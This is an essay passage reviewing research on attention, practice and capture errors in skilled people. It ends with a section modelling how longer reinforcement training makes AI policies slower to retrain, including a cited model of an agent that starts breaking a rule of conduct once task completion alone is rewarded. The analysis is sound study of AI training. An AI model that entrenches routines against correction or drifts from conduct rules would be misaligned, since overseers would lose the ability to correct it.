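In *Reconsidering the trade-off between expertise and flexibility* (2010), Dane gave a more specific account of when experts become inflexible. He used "cognitive entrenchment" for a high level of stability in an expert's schemas, which are organised bodies of knowledge about some part of the world. Experts have more facts in their schemas and more connections between them, so changing one belief may disturb many others. But Dane argued that entrenchment also depends on the task environment and on where experts direct their attention. Experts whose work keeps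 changing have to keep revising what they know, and those who also attend to matters outside their field are less likely to treat its assumptions as fixed.

Dane's paper is theoretical and draws on earlier findings, such as those about bridge players and accountants, rather than a new experiment. The chess results fit his theory reasonably well, since chess players constantly meet new positions, but they would fit many other theories too. His theory does make a testable prediction, that two people with equal amounts of practice should differ in flexibility if one has worked under stable conditions and the other under changing ones. Experts and novices differ in both the amount and the variety of their practice, so experimenters have since had to train people themselves to separate the two.

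## 2001 to 2021: whether skilled people stop attending to what they do

Reason thought that practised people slip because they stop checking what they are doing. His diary studies could not confirm this, since people who notice a slip can only guess afterwards where their attention was. Sports psychologists later tested the idea by controlling what people attended to. They mostly wanted to explain choking, in which a skilled person performs worse under pressure, but their experiments are also relevant to slips.

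In *On the Fragility of Skilled Performance* (2001), Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr had novice and expert golfers putt on an indoor carpet towards a target 1.5 metres away. After at least 70 putts, each golfer described the last one in writing, in enough detail for a friend to repeat it. Arsal, Eccles and Ericsson report in *Cognitive Mediation of Putting* that the novices listed about two more steps in the mechanics of the putt than the experts. Beilock and Carr concluded that experts putt without attending to each step and so remember little of the putt.

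Beilock and Carr also trained 54 novices to putt well. Scientific American reported that one group practised normally, another practised while doing a distracting second task, and a third practised in front of a video camera after hearing that a golf professional would critique them. According to *Putting Pressure on Theories of Choking*, by Christensen, Sutton and McIlwain, the experimenters then put the golfers under pressure by offering each one $5 if he and a partner both improved by 20 per cent, and telling him that the partner had already done so. Putting got worse in the first two groups but not in the group that had practised on camera. Beilock and Carr inferred that pressure harms a practised skill by drawing attention to the movements, and that the third group had got used to this. Pressure did not harm performance on a form of alphabet arithmetic, which they thought still depended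 on conscious steps.

### Putting and dribbling with attention elsewhere

A memory test is indirect evidence of attention, because people can attend to something and then forget it. Beilock, Carr and colleagues (2002), in *When Paying Attention Becomes Counterproductive*, manipulated attention during the action. They recruited 21 students who had played at least two years of high school varsity golf or had a handicap below 8 (a lower handicap means a better player). The golfers putted from nine spots, each 1.2 to 1.5 metres from a square of tape where the ball was supposed to stop.

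Each golfer made 20 practice putts, then two more sets of 20. In one set, the golfer listened to tones and said "tone" whenever a particular one played. In the other, the golfer attended to the swing and said "stop" when the club head came to rest. Some golfers did the tone set first and others did the swing set first. On average, the ball stopped 15.1 cm from the target in practice, 13.7 cm with the tones and 19.4 cm with attention on the swing. The small improvement with the tones could easily be due to chance, but the decline with attention on the swing was large. The golfers missed only about one target tone in 40, so they were listening to the tones as they putted.

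The golfer didn't have to say "stop" until after the ball had left the club, so saying the word can't have spoiled the putt, though watching for the right moment to say it could have.

That experiment had no novices. The second experiment compared ten novice and ten experienced soccer players, all right-footed, who dribbled a ball around six cones as fast as they could, using only the assigned foot. In one condition they listened to a list of words and repeated the word "thorn" whenever they heard it. In the other they attended to the foot, and when a tone sounded they reported whether the inside or the outside had last touched the ball. The table gives the average times in seconds.

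| Players and foot | Practice | Listening for a word | Attending to the foot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, right foot | 10.3 | 9.7 | 8.8 |
| Novices, left foot | 11.0 | 10.5 | 9.3 |
| Experienced, right foot | 6.9 | 6.6 | 8.4 |
| Experienced, left foot | 7.9 | 8.2 | 7.0 |

Experienced players slowed by about a fifth when they attended to their right foot, but got faster when they attended to their left. Experts and novices differ in many ways besides practice, and comparing the two feet of the same player avoids those differences.

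The novices did better when they attended to the foot than when they listened for the word. Even when listening, they were a little faster than in the practice runs, although psychologists often cite this experiment as evidence that a second task harms beginners. The practice runs always came first, so the novices may still have been warming up. Earlier putting experiments by Beilock, Carr and a colleague are better evidence of harm. Novices who listened for a target word putted less accurately than when they only putted, and remembered fewer of the words. Experienced golfers putted as well as before and remembered as many words as when they only listened.

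Beilock and colleagues explain the harm to experts with the psychologist Richard Masters's idea that attention breaks a smooth sequence back into separate steps. The person then has to start each step separately, and each join between steps is a new opportunity for error. Reason had described something similar in his slips of overattention. Attending to a skill before performing it may also do harm. The University of Michigan's *Overthinking and motor skills* describes an experiment in which 80 golfers learned a putt and then spent several minutes either describing it or doing something unrelated. Among the more skilled golfers, those who had described the putt needed twice as many attempts to sink it afterwards as those who had not.

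All this is good evidence that skilled people *can* perform a familiar movement with their attention elsewhere. It doesn't show whether they normally do, which depends partly on what they attend to when nobody gives them instructions.

### What golfers think about when left alone

Arsal and colleagues doubted that the written descriptions from 2001 showed whether skilled people stop attending to what they do. Writing instructions for a friend is different from reporting one's own thoughts, and the golfers wrote them after the putt. By then they had also putted dozens of times, often from the same spot, whereas every putt on a golf course is from somewhere new.

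Researchers asked 52 golfers to think aloud while putting. The 26 more skilled golfers had an average handicap of about 4, and the 26 less skilled about 23. Each golfer putted over one metre and two metres, twice from each starting spot before moving to another. The more skilled golfers voiced about six relevant thoughts per putt, compared with four for the others, which is the opposite of what we would expect if skill removed thought.

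Both groups voiced less than one thought per putt about the mechanics of the movement, with no significant difference between them. The skilled golfers talked more about the distance, the path of the ball and how hard to hit it. They also voiced more thoughts on the first putt from a new spot than on the second (6.3 against 5.6), which the less skilled golfers didn't reliably do.

The better golfers also took longer over each putt, about 22 seconds compared with 18 for the others, which gave them more time to talk. They may have taken longer because they had more to think about. A spoken thought also doesn't necessarily guide the action. A golfer could remark that a putt is long, yet adjust her stroke to the distance without using that thought. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that skilled golfers have stopped thinking about what they do.

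Another weakness of the experiments with instructed attention is that the experimenters chose what the golfers had to monitor. A good golfer may never normally think about when the club head stops. Arsal and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment by Toner and Moran in which expert golfers consciously corrected a flaw of their own choosing and putted no worse. Some of the harm in the earlier experiments may therefore come from attending to something unfamiliar.

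Christensen and colleagues also object that the tones used in the second tasks have no emotional significance, so they distract people much less than the prospect of an embarrassing failure. They describe the best evidence against their view, Rob Gray's 2004 experiment on baseball batting. Skilled batters swung at a simulated ball and, when a tone sounded, reported either its pitch or whether the bat was moving up or down. Of the two tasks, only reporting the bat's direction made them hit worse. They also hit worse when Gray offered money for improvement, but they got better at reporting the bat's direction, as one would expect if pressure had turned their attention to the swing. Distraction by worry might also contribute, but it doesn't easily explain why their reports got better.

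### The perils of automaticity

Toner and colleagues argued in 2015 that researchers had praised automaticity and neglected what can go wrong with it. They used Reason's categories of mistakes, slips and lapses to examine the errors of athletes, dancers and musicians. Their examples rest on very different kinds of evidence.

| Kind of error | Examples from experiments | Examples from interviews, observation or anecdote |
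|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | Chess players who miss a better move; basketball players who overlook a free teammate | Coaches whose "if-then" rules may narrow players' attention |
| Slips | Lever presses that persist after they stop being appropriate; dancers who wobble when told not to; footballers' penalties | Pilots in new cockpits; an acrobat who relaxed too early |
| Lapses | None | A mountain biker who forgot his or her speed; orienteers who lose their place on the map; musicians who miss a change of mood |

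The basketball experiment, by Furley, Memmert and Heller, used photographs of play taken from the attacker's viewpoint, with one teammate always unguarded. Players holding an image of a particular teammate in mind tended to pass to someone who resembled that image, even when another pass was better. But the players were remembering the image deliberately, so the experiment is only weak evidence about the effects of long practice.

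The dancers and footballers illustrate what the psychologist Daniel Wegner called ironic processes. He proposed that when people try to avoid something, an automatic process monitors for signs of it, and under strain that process can cause what they wanted to avoid. Skilled dancers on a balance board made more unwanted movements when told not to wobble than when told to hold the board steady. Toner and colleagues concede that other experiments found the reverse, with golfers missing to the right after being told not to miss to the left. These ironic errors aren't capture errors, because wobbling isn't a routine that dancers have practised. Only the lever-press and pilot examples, both from the older work on habit lag, involve a practised response that replaces the intended one.

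In the interviews, one elite acrobat recalled relaxing near the end of a routine that was going well and then making a mistake. Big-wave surfers described watching the water ahead while listening to the wave behind them. Such reports help show what experts try to attend to, but they are weak evidence about what causes errors, because an acrobat who falls will search his memory for a moment of inattention, and nobody interviews him about the times he relaxed and landed safely.

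Gabriele Wulf asked Cirque du Soleil acrobats to balance on an inflated disc. They adjusted faster without instructions than when told to attend to the disc or to their feet. Wulf attributes this to reflexes, while Toner and colleagues suggest that the acrobats were relying on a trained awareness of their bodies. The experiment doesn't clearly support either side because nobody checked what the acrobats were attending to.

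Toner and colleagues also report a result that counts against their own argument. In 1989 Brown and Carr had people perform sequences of key presses while remembering strings of digits, and found no slips at the transitions, where they should occur if Reason's account is right. This may be because people know few other sequences that begin the same way as one they learn in a laboratory, but this is a guess. The study was one of the few on such errors to control how automatic the action was, so it deserves more weight than another anecdote.

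### Meshed control

Christensen, Sutton and McIlwain (2016), in *Cognition in Skilled Action*, proposed that automatic and cognitive processes work together, or "mesh", in skilled action. In their account, automatic processes handle most of the execution, while the skilled person attends to the situation and what to do about it.

A tennis player might plan to stay at the back of the court, then see during a rally that the plan isn't working and decide to approach the net. Practice then lets her play most of the volley automatically, including setting the exact angle of the racket. Christensen and colleagues call these three levels strategic control, situation control and implementation control. They expect practice to automate implementation most, because the relation between a movement and its effect is fairly stable. A car's brakes work much the same way on every trip, while the traffic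 varies. The levels also influence each other, so a driver who notices ice can deliberately brake more gently.

Mesh theory agrees with Beilock and Carr about much of what happens in a putt. Both predict that a good golfer can make the stroke largely without attending to it, and neither predicts any benefit from watching the club head. They disagree about whether thinking contributes to ordinary skilled performance or only interrupts it. The evidence from golfers who thought aloud favours mesh theory, since the skilled ones thought more when the situation changed.

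The disagreement is also narrower than it looks, because Beilock and colleagues distinguished attention to the steps of a movement from attention to the plan before it and the result after it. They did not claim that all attention hurts experts, and they suggested that thinking about plans and results could help by keeping people from interfering with the steps.

Practice had freed Norman's attention from steering on his drive home, but he gave that attention to a conversation rather than to the route, as a driver who meshed control well would have done. Toner and colleagues, drawing on the mesh theory, say that performers err when they fail to shift from automatic to attentive control at the right time. That describes Norman's error well enough, but to predict such errors, the theory would also have to explain when the shift will fail.

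### Attention to the choice, not the movement

Slips suggest that control of a movement and control over which action to perform can fail separately. In Mylopoulos's example, someone distractedly pours orange juice over cereal. The person grips the carton, tilts it and hits the bowl, all without error. Attending more closely to the wrist might make the pouring neater, but it wouldn't correct the choice of juice.

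Putting in a laboratory is a poor test of whether inattention leads to capture errors. The golfer always has to make the ball stop on the same target, and a tone never tells her to putt somewhere else. She has no exception to overlook, so she can't make a capture error however little she attends. The finding that a second task doesn't impair experts' performance therefore holds for the stable part of a skill. It doesn't show that a nurse can safely think about something else while giving a familiar drug, because a prescription can change.

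The soccer experiment contained a slight conflict, although the researchers didn't design it as one. Right-footed players had to dribble with only the left foot, so touching the ball with the right would have been something like a capture error. The experienced players made no such errors while listening for the word. But each run lasted only about eight seconds and began just after the experimenter had named the foot, so the instruction was still fresh, unlike Norman's intention when he reached the junction.

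In a better test, golfers would putt to one target many times, and on rare trials a light would signal them to putt to another. Some would listen for tones, some would attend to their swing and some would watch for the light. If practised golfers who listened for tones kept putting to the old target, low attention would be unsafe even though their strokes stayed accurate. Those who attended to their swing should do no better, because a good swing feels the same when it is aimed at the wrong target.

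None of the experiments here has that design, so the case for attending to the choice point is an inference, but some experts seem to work this way. Toner and colleagues describe concert soloists who learn a set of landmarks in a piece, such as the boundary between two sections or a change of feeling, and check at each one that the performance is going as planned. A few of the landmarks concern technique, such as a change in the direction of the bow, but the soloists don't monitor every movement in between. An orienteer told interviewers that he used easy stretches of road to study a later part of the map, so the attention he no longer needed for running went to choices he hadn't reached yet.

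Checking only at the points where a person makes a choice may not be enough. Botvinick and Bylsma (2005), in *Distraction and action slips in an everyday task*, concluded from their coffee-making experiment that people have to keep track of where they are throughout a task. If so, an interruption well before a choice could cause an error when the person reaches it, even if they are paying attention again by then.

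Köster (2021), in *Are Action Slips Goal-Directed after All?*, offers a different explanation, with some experimental support. The paper proposes that a person who slips is pursuing a goal but retrieves the wrong information about which action leads to which result, rather than carrying out a habit set off by a cue. If so, attention at the choice point helps only if it brings back the right information. A driver can look straight at the junction and still turn for home if seeing it doesn't remind her that she meant to pick up fish.

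## 2017 to 2026: experiments that vary the amount of practice

To find out how practice itself affects errors, psychologists have to train people from scratch, give some of them more practice than others, and then give everyone the same test. Several groups have done this, and their results support part of the strength claim. A few thousand repetitions can leave people with a response that interferes when the task changes. It is much less clear that further practice makes the interference worse, and in several experiments it made no measurable difference.

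### Faster work and lost places

Practice can increase one kind of slip without strengthening a habit. PsyPost's *Skilled workers more prone to mistakes when interrupted* (2017) describes an experiment by Erik Altmann and Zach Hambrick of Michigan State University, in which 224 people worked through a procedure on a computer in two sessions on separate days. A simple typing task interrupted them at random moments. They then had to remember their last step and choose the next one.

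People were faster in the second session and more accurate on most measures, but after an interruption they resumed at the wrong step more often than in the first session.

Altmann's explanation is that "the faster things happen, the worse we remember them". Suppose someone takes four seconds over each step and comes back after an interruption of ten seconds. Her last step is then about ten seconds old and the one before it about 14. If practice has cut each step to two seconds, the two memories are ten and 12 seconds old, and it's harder to tell which is the more recent. (These figures are invented.)

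In an earlier experiment, *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014) found that interruptions averaging 4.4 seconds tripled the rate of sequence errors on the next trial. Even interruptions of 2.8 seconds, about as long as one step of the task, doubled it. Other errors didn't increase, so the interruptions seem to have disturbed people's memory of where they were in the task rather than their attention in general.

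The 2017 result is unusually good evidence for the rate claim because Altmann and Hambrick compared the same people on the same task, with a similar opportunity for error at each interruption. General carelessness is an unlikely explanation, since most other measures improved. But the participants had only two sessions of practice, which is too little to become an expert. Altmann thinks that experts who work quickly and accurately have probably found ways to keep their place.

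Losing one's place is also different from capture. A nurse who gives a second dose because she can't remember giving the first is following the right routine from the wrong point; no stronger routine has replaced it. If Altmann is right that the harm comes from speed, someone who had practised just as much but still worked slowly should be no worse off than a beginner. A tick on a chart would help the nurse, but it wouldn't have helped Norman, because his error at the junction didn't come from forgetting which turns he had made.

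### Responses that no longer pay

Many researchers study habits directly with a test borrowed from work on rats. The experimenter trains a person to make a response, makes its result worthless, and watches whether the person keeps responding. After long training, rats keep pressing a lever even when they no longer want the food it delivers. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported the same effect in people. Participants who had practiced for three days were more likely than those who had practiced for one day to keep pressing a key for a snack they had already eaten their fill of.

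That experiment had 31 participants, and for years it was the only one to show such an effect of long training in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reported five attempts to produce the effect, with 304 participants in all. In one, people pressed a pedal to avoid an electric shock to the wrist, and then the experimenter disconnected the electrodes on one side. In another, they avoided an unpleasant noise in one ear, and then the experimenter took away the earpiece. In a third, they earned coins by pressing the right key for each picture, and then a "stock market crash" turned some of the coins into losses. The last two copied Tricomi's experiment as closely as possible.

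| Task | People | Less practice | More practice | Less flexible after more practice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding shocks | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal | No |
| Avoiding noise | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal | Not consistently |
| Earning coins | 43 | 32 trials per picture | 160 trials per picture | No |
| Earning snacks (New York) | 64 | About 1,900 presses | About 8,600 presses | No |
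| Earning snacks (Amsterdam) | 51 | About 2,100 presses | About 11,400 presses | No |

In the noise experiment, people who had 48 practice trials seemed less flexible than people who had four, but people who had 96 did not. If practice had caused the inflexibility, doubling it shouldn't have made the effect disappear.

In each of the last three experiments, the data were about four times as probable if extra practice made no difference as if it did. This is moderate evidence that extra practice made no difference, whereas a failure to find an effect can mean only that the experiment was too small.

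The tests may also have been too easy. In the shock experiment, people cut their responses by 74 percentage points on the disconnected side and by 2 points on the other. Anyone who has just watched the electrodes come off knows there is nothing left to avoid and only has to sit still. A habit would have to be very strong to show up in such a test.

The Amsterdam experiment also included a faster test that showed each picture for only 800 milliseconds. Both groups still did well, pressing on average 22 times out of 27 for the snack they wanted and fewer than three times for the other snack. People with three days of practice were more likely to report that they had pressed "without having to consciously remember to". Practice may have made the action feel more automatic without making it harder to withhold, although the groups did not differ reliably on the questionnaire as a whole.

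Tricomi then joined Pool, Gera and colleagues in a larger study, *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression of habitual control* (2022), which repeated her experiment in four laboratories with a preregistered analysis. They analysed 306 people, who had either two training sessions on one day or 12 sessions over three days. The extra training had no significant effect in any of the five samples, including one in which people lay still on their backs while a speaker played the noise of a brain scanner, to match the conditions of Tricomi's original experiment.

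The averages do not show that about two-thirds of the participants in each group hardly changed their pressing when the snack lost its appeal (101 of the 149 people with one day of training and 111 of the 157 with three). Pool and colleagues suggest that the task makes most people habitual so quickly that more training has little further effect. The race model predicts a similar levelling off. But pressing the key took almost no effort and participants did not have to eat what they earned, so they may not have cared whether they pressed.

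Pool and colleagues also looked for differences between people. Among the 199 who had completed questionnaires, longer training did reduce flexibility in those who reported little anxiety, worry and isolation, while those who reported a lot were already inflexible after one day. This might explain Tricomi's original result, since anxious people are less likely to volunteer for a brain scan. But they found the pattern by exploring their data, so it needs a planned test.

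Even a perfect version of the snack test would not closely resemble a capture error, because a person who is full no longer wants the result of the action and should do nothing, whereas Norman still wanted fish. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) begin with a closer case, a professor who heads for the door he has used for years although he knows it is closed for renovations. He still wants to get into the building but has to go another way. To imitate this in a laboratory, the experimenter has to replace the old response with a new one.

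### Habits that appear only under time pressure

In *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation*, Hardwick and colleagues (2019) varied the amount of practice on a keyboard task. They suspected that people in earlier experiments had formed habits but avoided acting on them by taking time to respond.

Twenty-two participants rested four fingers on four keys and learned which key went with each of four Phoenician letters. Each participant learned two sets of letters. They practised one set for 4,000 trials over four days and stopped practising the other once they had pressed the right key for each letter five times in a row. The experimenters then swapped the keys for two of the four letters in each set.

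Without a time limit, people learned the new arrangement in 40 to 44 trials on average, whether they had practised the old one for four days or hardly at all. This result alone would have looked like another failure to produce a habit.

Participants then took the forced-response test, in which they heard four evenly spaced tones and had to press a key exactly on the fourth. The experimenters controlled how long participants had to prepare by varying when the letter appeared in the 1.2 seconds before that tone.

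When people had less than about 300 milliseconds to respond, they had to guess, and were right about a quarter of the time. Between 300 and 600 milliseconds, they tended to press the old key for a swapped letter if they had practised it for four days, but not if they had barely practised it. With more time, they shifted to the new key, and with 900 milliseconds or more they usually pressed it, although after four days of practice they still occasionally pressed the old one.

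In the first 300 milliseconds in which a correct answer was possible, people pressed the old key 25 percentage points more often for the practised letters than for the barely practised ones. In the next 300 milliseconds, the gap was 7 points. Familiarity with the task can't explain the difference, because half of the participants took the test with the barely practised letters after the four days of practice, and they showed no habit with those letters.

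Hardwick and colleagues explain these results with a model a little different from Logan's race. In a race, the first response to finish is the one the person makes. In their model, the old response gets ready first but then waits. If the new response is ready before the person moves, it replaces the old one. Leaving out guesses and lapses, the chance of an old response at time *t* is

P(old response) = P(old one ready by *t*) × P(new one not ready by *t*)

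In an invented example, the old response is ready after 400 milliseconds on average (standard deviation 80) and the new one after 550 (standard deviation 120), and both times are normally distributed. At 450 milliseconds, the old response is ready 73 per cent of the time and the new one is not yet ready 80 per cent of the time, so the person presses the old key about 59 per cent of the time. At 200 milliseconds, neither response is likely to be ready, and she guesses. At one second, the new response is almost certainly ready, and the habit has no visible effect even though the old response was ready first.

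### From 4,000 trials to 20,000

In a second experiment, 14 other people practised for 20 days, about 20,000 trials in all, before the experimenters swapped the keys.

| | Barely practised | 4 days | 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 22 | The same 22 | 14 others |
| Trials needed to learn the swap, without a time limit | 40–44 | 40–44 | 76 |
| People whose responses fitted a model with a habit better than one without | 1 of 22 | 17 of 22 | 14 of 14 |
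| Old-key presses when time was very short | – | 25 points more than when barely practised | 10 points more than after 4 days |

Of the studies covered here, this one comes closest to testing the strength claim directly, and its results agree with the claim. People with more practice were more likely to give the old response when the situation required a different one. However, most of the increase came early. The rate of these errors rose by 25 percentage points over the first 4,000 trials and by about ten more over the next 16,000.

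Hardwick and colleagues doubt that those last 16,000 trials strengthened the habit itself. They point out that practice had also made people faster. After 20 days, responses to the letters that had kept their keys were ready about 48 milliseconds sooner than after four days. When the old response is ready sooner, there is more time to make it by mistake before the new one replaces it. In the invented example, moving the old response from 400 milliseconds to 350 raises the chance of pressing the old key at 450 milliseconds from 59 to 71 per cent, even though the new response is just as quick. When the researchers changed only the speed of the old response in their model of the four-day group, the model closely predicted the actual increase.

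The strength claim is about which response prevails, so it can be true whether the cause is speed or some other kind of strength. The cause matters more to someone trying to avoid the error. If practice has changed only speed, waiting a moment should work nearly as well after 20 days of practice as after four. The data fit this, since the two groups differed by only about one percentage point with another 300 milliseconds to prepare.

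However, correct responses to the swapped letters were 155 milliseconds slower than responses to the unchanged letters after four days and 156 milliseconds slower after 20. So the new responses also seem to have become about 48 milliseconds faster, although this difference between the groups was not statistically significant. If both responses really sped up equally, the average gap between them didn't widen, and the earlier arrival of the old response can't be the whole explanation. The old response's timing may have become more regular, or the habit may have become stronger after all.

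The comparison between four and 20 days of practice is also weaker than the one between four days and almost none. The experimenters did not randomly assign people to the longer course, and those who took it, unlike the four-day group, also practised the old keys in about 2,500 forced-response trials. A randomised experiment with several amounts of practice between 100 and 20,000 trials would show much more clearly where the curve flattens.

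### Haste and divided attention

People with 20 days of practice made more old-key errors than the four-day group, even when the experimenters told everyone that they could take as long as they liked. These errors tended to be fast. The four-day group slowed down after the swap, which prevented most of their old responses.

The longer practice may have taught people to hurry, because for four weeks they had tried to beat their best time on each block of trials. Wong, Goldsmith and colleagues found in *Reaction times can reflect habits rather than computations* that when one task requires a particular reaction time, people tend to carry that timing over into later tasks. Practice could therefore cause capture errors both by getting the old response ready sooner and by making people less inclined to wait for the new one. The second effect resembles Reason's idea that practised people stop checking,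 and an instruction to slow down might reduce it.

Neither effect explains Norman's missed turn very well. A driver approaching a junction usually has several seconds, far more than the participants needed to suppress the old response. Norman also had to remember an intention he had formed earlier, while Hardwick's participants had just been learning the new keys and had little else to think about.

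Giving people something else to think about does make such errors more likely. In *Taxing working memory shifts the balance from goals to stimulus-response habits*, Van Timmeren, Watson and colleagues (2022) gave half of their participants an extra memory task during a test of action slips. As the researchers had predicted, those participants more often failed to hold back a response whose result had lost its value. Perhaps the extra task left less room in memory for the new instructions. An experimenter could imitate Norman's drive more closely by varying both the amount of practice and the memory load, while giving people as much time as they wanted.

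### Habits within a skill

Hardwick's participants only had to match a letter to a key, but most real skills involve many decisions. Like Haith and Krakauer in their example of the driver at a red light, Du and colleagues argue that practice can make some of these decisions habitual while others stay flexible. Someone making coffee for a friend might choose the right cup and the right coffee but add milk out of habit, even though she knows he can't digest it. A soccer player may be inventive about where to pass but always kick with the same foot. If so, it would make little sense to ask how habitual a whole skill has become after ten years.

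Some of these habits persist despite much further practice. Du and colleagues describe an experiment in which people learned to divide a sequence of actions into particular groups. When they moved on to longer and harder sequences, they tended to keep the old groups even after two more weeks of training, although other groupings could have improved their performance. By repeating the task, they were probably practising the old grouping too.

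Du and colleagues think that experts improve partly by breaking such habits. A high jumper who wants to replace the straddle with the Fosbury flop, in which the jumper goes over the bar backwards, has to give up an automatic movement, attend to each part of the new one, and practise until the new movement is automatic too. She will probably jump worse for a while. These experiments have not shown that people become experts this way. If the theory is right, though, an athlete who has abandoned many routines could find it much easier to abandon another than someone who has practised for the same number of hours but never abandoned one.

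### Varied practice

The order of practice affects how well people learn. A tennis player could hit 50 forehands and then 50 backhands, or mix them at random. Broadbent and colleagues (2017) explain that people who practise in random order improve less during training but later remember more and transfer the skill better to new conditions. *Practice schedules affect how learners correct their errors* reports the same advantage of mixed practice in 84 young adults learning to estimate time intervals.

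These results don't show that mixed practice prevents capture errors. A tennis player who copes well with a new opponent may still find it hard to give a different response to a familiar cue. Hardwick's participants practised their letters in a mixed order, with the same letter appearing at most twice in a row, but they still formed habits. Each letter always went with the same key, a condition Shiffrin and Schneider had called consistent mapping.

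The number of available responses doesn't seem to fully explain why practice sometimes has no effect either. De Wit and colleagues mention evidence that rats stay flexible through long training if they can choose between two responses, and suggest that this might explain why practice had no effect in some of their own experiments. But longer practice also had no effect in their snack experiments, where only one key was active at a time.

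Whether the same cue sometimes calls for a different response may matter more. Under Shiffrin and Schneider's varied mapping, it often did, and people never developed automatic detection. They stayed flexible but missed out on much of the speed that makes practice worthwhile. A mostly consistent routine with occasional exceptions might be a better compromise, since it would also give people a reason to keep checking.

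An experimenter could test this by giving every participant 4,000 trials and varying how many were exceptions. The final test would have to include an exception that no participant had seen. Otherwise, people might succeed only because they had learned a second routine, like the chess specialists who knew when their usual plan was wrong but then rejected it in a position where it was right again.

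## 2018 to 2026: whether longer training makes AI policies harder to move from a routine

When Shiffrin and Schneider swapped targets and distractors, their participants immediately did worse than beginners, then recovered only slowly. The drop and the slow recovery are different kinds of harm, but they are hard to measure separately in people, who keep learning during a test. This is easy with an AI policy, because a researcher can freeze the policy and record what it does in a changed situation, or let training continue and count the steps until it responds correctly.

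Longer training can have very different effects on how many errors a policy makes when the situation changes and how much retraining it then needs. Two policies may make almost the same number of errors, although one needs ten times as much retraining as the other.

### A policy with two actions

Consider a policy that meets the same situation again and again and has two actions, a routine and an alternative. Let *p* be the chance that it chooses the routine, and let *z* be the log-odds of the routine:

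*z* = ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)]

*z* is 0 when the two actions are equally likely and about 4.6 when the policy chooses the routine 99 per cent of the time. Researchers call this a softmax policy. Language models choose each piece of text in much the same way, but from many thousands of options.

Suppose the routine earns more reward. A common form of reinforcement learning nudges *z* in whichever direction raises the average reward, and on average *z* then changes at the rate

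d*z*/d*t* = *p*(1 − *p*) × reward gap

The reward gap is the routine's reward minus the alternative's. In *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025) derived a rule for any number of actions. With two actions, their rule is the same as this one apart from a constant factor. The policy learns by comparing the actions it tries, so it learns fastest when it tries both equally often and hardly at all when it almost never tries one of them.

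If we choose units of time that absorb the reward gap and the learning rate, the training needed to get from an even chance to a given *z* is

time = 2*z* + 2 sinh *z* = 2*z* + e^*z* − e^(−*z*)

For a strong routine, most of this comes from e^*z*, the odds of choosing the routine. Reaching a 99 per cent probability (odds of 99 to 1) takes about 108 units, and reaching 99.9 per cent (999 to 1) takes about 1,013.

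If the two rewards then swap, the rate changes sign but not size. *z* therefore retraces its path, and getting back to 50 per cent takes exactly as long as the training did.

| Training time | Wrong choices just after the swap | Time to get back to 50%, learning from rewards | Time to get back to 50%, if the trainer shows the right action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 90% | 13 | 3.1 |
| 108 | 99% | 108 | 5.6 |
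| 1,013 | 99.9% | 1,013 | 7.9 |

Increasing training from 108 units to 1,013 hardly changes the policy's immediate behaviour, but it makes relearning from rewards almost ten times as slow. For nearly nine-tenths of the time it takes to get back to 50 per cent, the more heavily trained policy still chooses the old routine in more than 99 per cent of choices, so someone watching might conclude that the relearning had failed.

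The policy relearns slowly because it rarely tries the alternative, and so rarely receives the larger reward that the alternative now gives. A trainer can avoid this by showing it the right action every time and adjusting *z* to make that action more likely. With this method, the extra training slows relearning by only about 40 per cent. How hard a policy is to retrain therefore depends on the retraining method.

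How hard a policy is to move also depends on the details of the reward method. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, generates a group of answers to the same question, compares each score with the group's average, and divides by the spread of the scores. This gives rare successes more weight. With very large groups, a policy would need about 20 units to get back to 50 per cent from 99 per cent, and 63 from 99.9 per cent. In practice the groups are often small, and a policy learns nothing from a group in which all the scores are the same. A policy at 99.9 per cent produces at least one alternative in fewer than 1 per cent of groups of eight.

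These figures assume that the policy starts from an even chance, that training follows the average rate exactly, that the reward gap is the same size after the swap, and that nothing else affects *z*. Real training usually violates several of these assumptions. Developers may reward a policy for trying varied actions or penalise it for drifting far from its starting point, and both keep *p* further from 1. A real network also uses the same weights in many situations, so training on one task can strengthen or weaken a routine in another. The starting point also matters, since an action that begins at 1 per cent needs 108 units to reach 50 per cent. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* explores these effects, including what the group calls "rich-get-richer dynamics".

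A policy that counts rewards would relearn differently. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models an agent that tracks how often its environment has rewarded finishing a task and how often it has rewarded following a rule of conduct. As in the softmax example, the deeper the agent's learning, the more contrary training it takes to reverse, but the agent can start violating the rule long before the reversal.

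For example, suppose the agent starts with one imaginary reward for each action, and the environment then rewards good conduct 1,000 times. If the environment rewards only finishing the task from then on, the agent needs another 1,000 rewards before it breaks the rule half the time, but only about 110 before it does so 10 per cent of the time. The softmax policy trained to 99.9 per cent would depart from its routine 10 per cent of the time only after almost 99 per cent of its relearning period. Brennan and colleagues also find that a limited memory weakens the protection. An agent that remembered only its last 50 rewards would break the rule half the time after 25 contrary ones, however long its earlier training had lasted.

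### When one action is right too often

In the softmax example, the policy gets no information about the swapped rewards until it tries the alternative. In a capture error, by contrast, the person has the information but fails to use it. *Connect the Dots* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) analyses a case closer to a capture error, a "contextual bandit" in which the policy's input indicates which action is right.

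In their model, the policy sees one of two contexts before each choice. In the first, action 1 pays 0.6 and action 2 pays 0.4. In the second, the payoffs are the other way round. The policy sees both numbers and computes

log-odds of action 1 = (*w*₁ × payoff of action 1 − *w*₂ × payoff of action 2) + (*b*₁ − *b*₂)

Training adjusts the two weights, *w*₁ and *w*₂, and the two biases, *b*₁ and *b*₂. The weights' contribution differs between the two contexts. The difference between the biases is the same in both, so it works as a preference for one action regardless of context.

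If the two contexts are equally common, their effects on the biases cancel. The biases stay at zero, the weights grow, and the policy approaches a perfect score in both contexts. If the first context is more common, a preference for action 1 starts to grow with the first training step, and it earns reward most of the time. The weights improve much more slowly, because the contexts differ only by the gap between 0.6 and 0.4.

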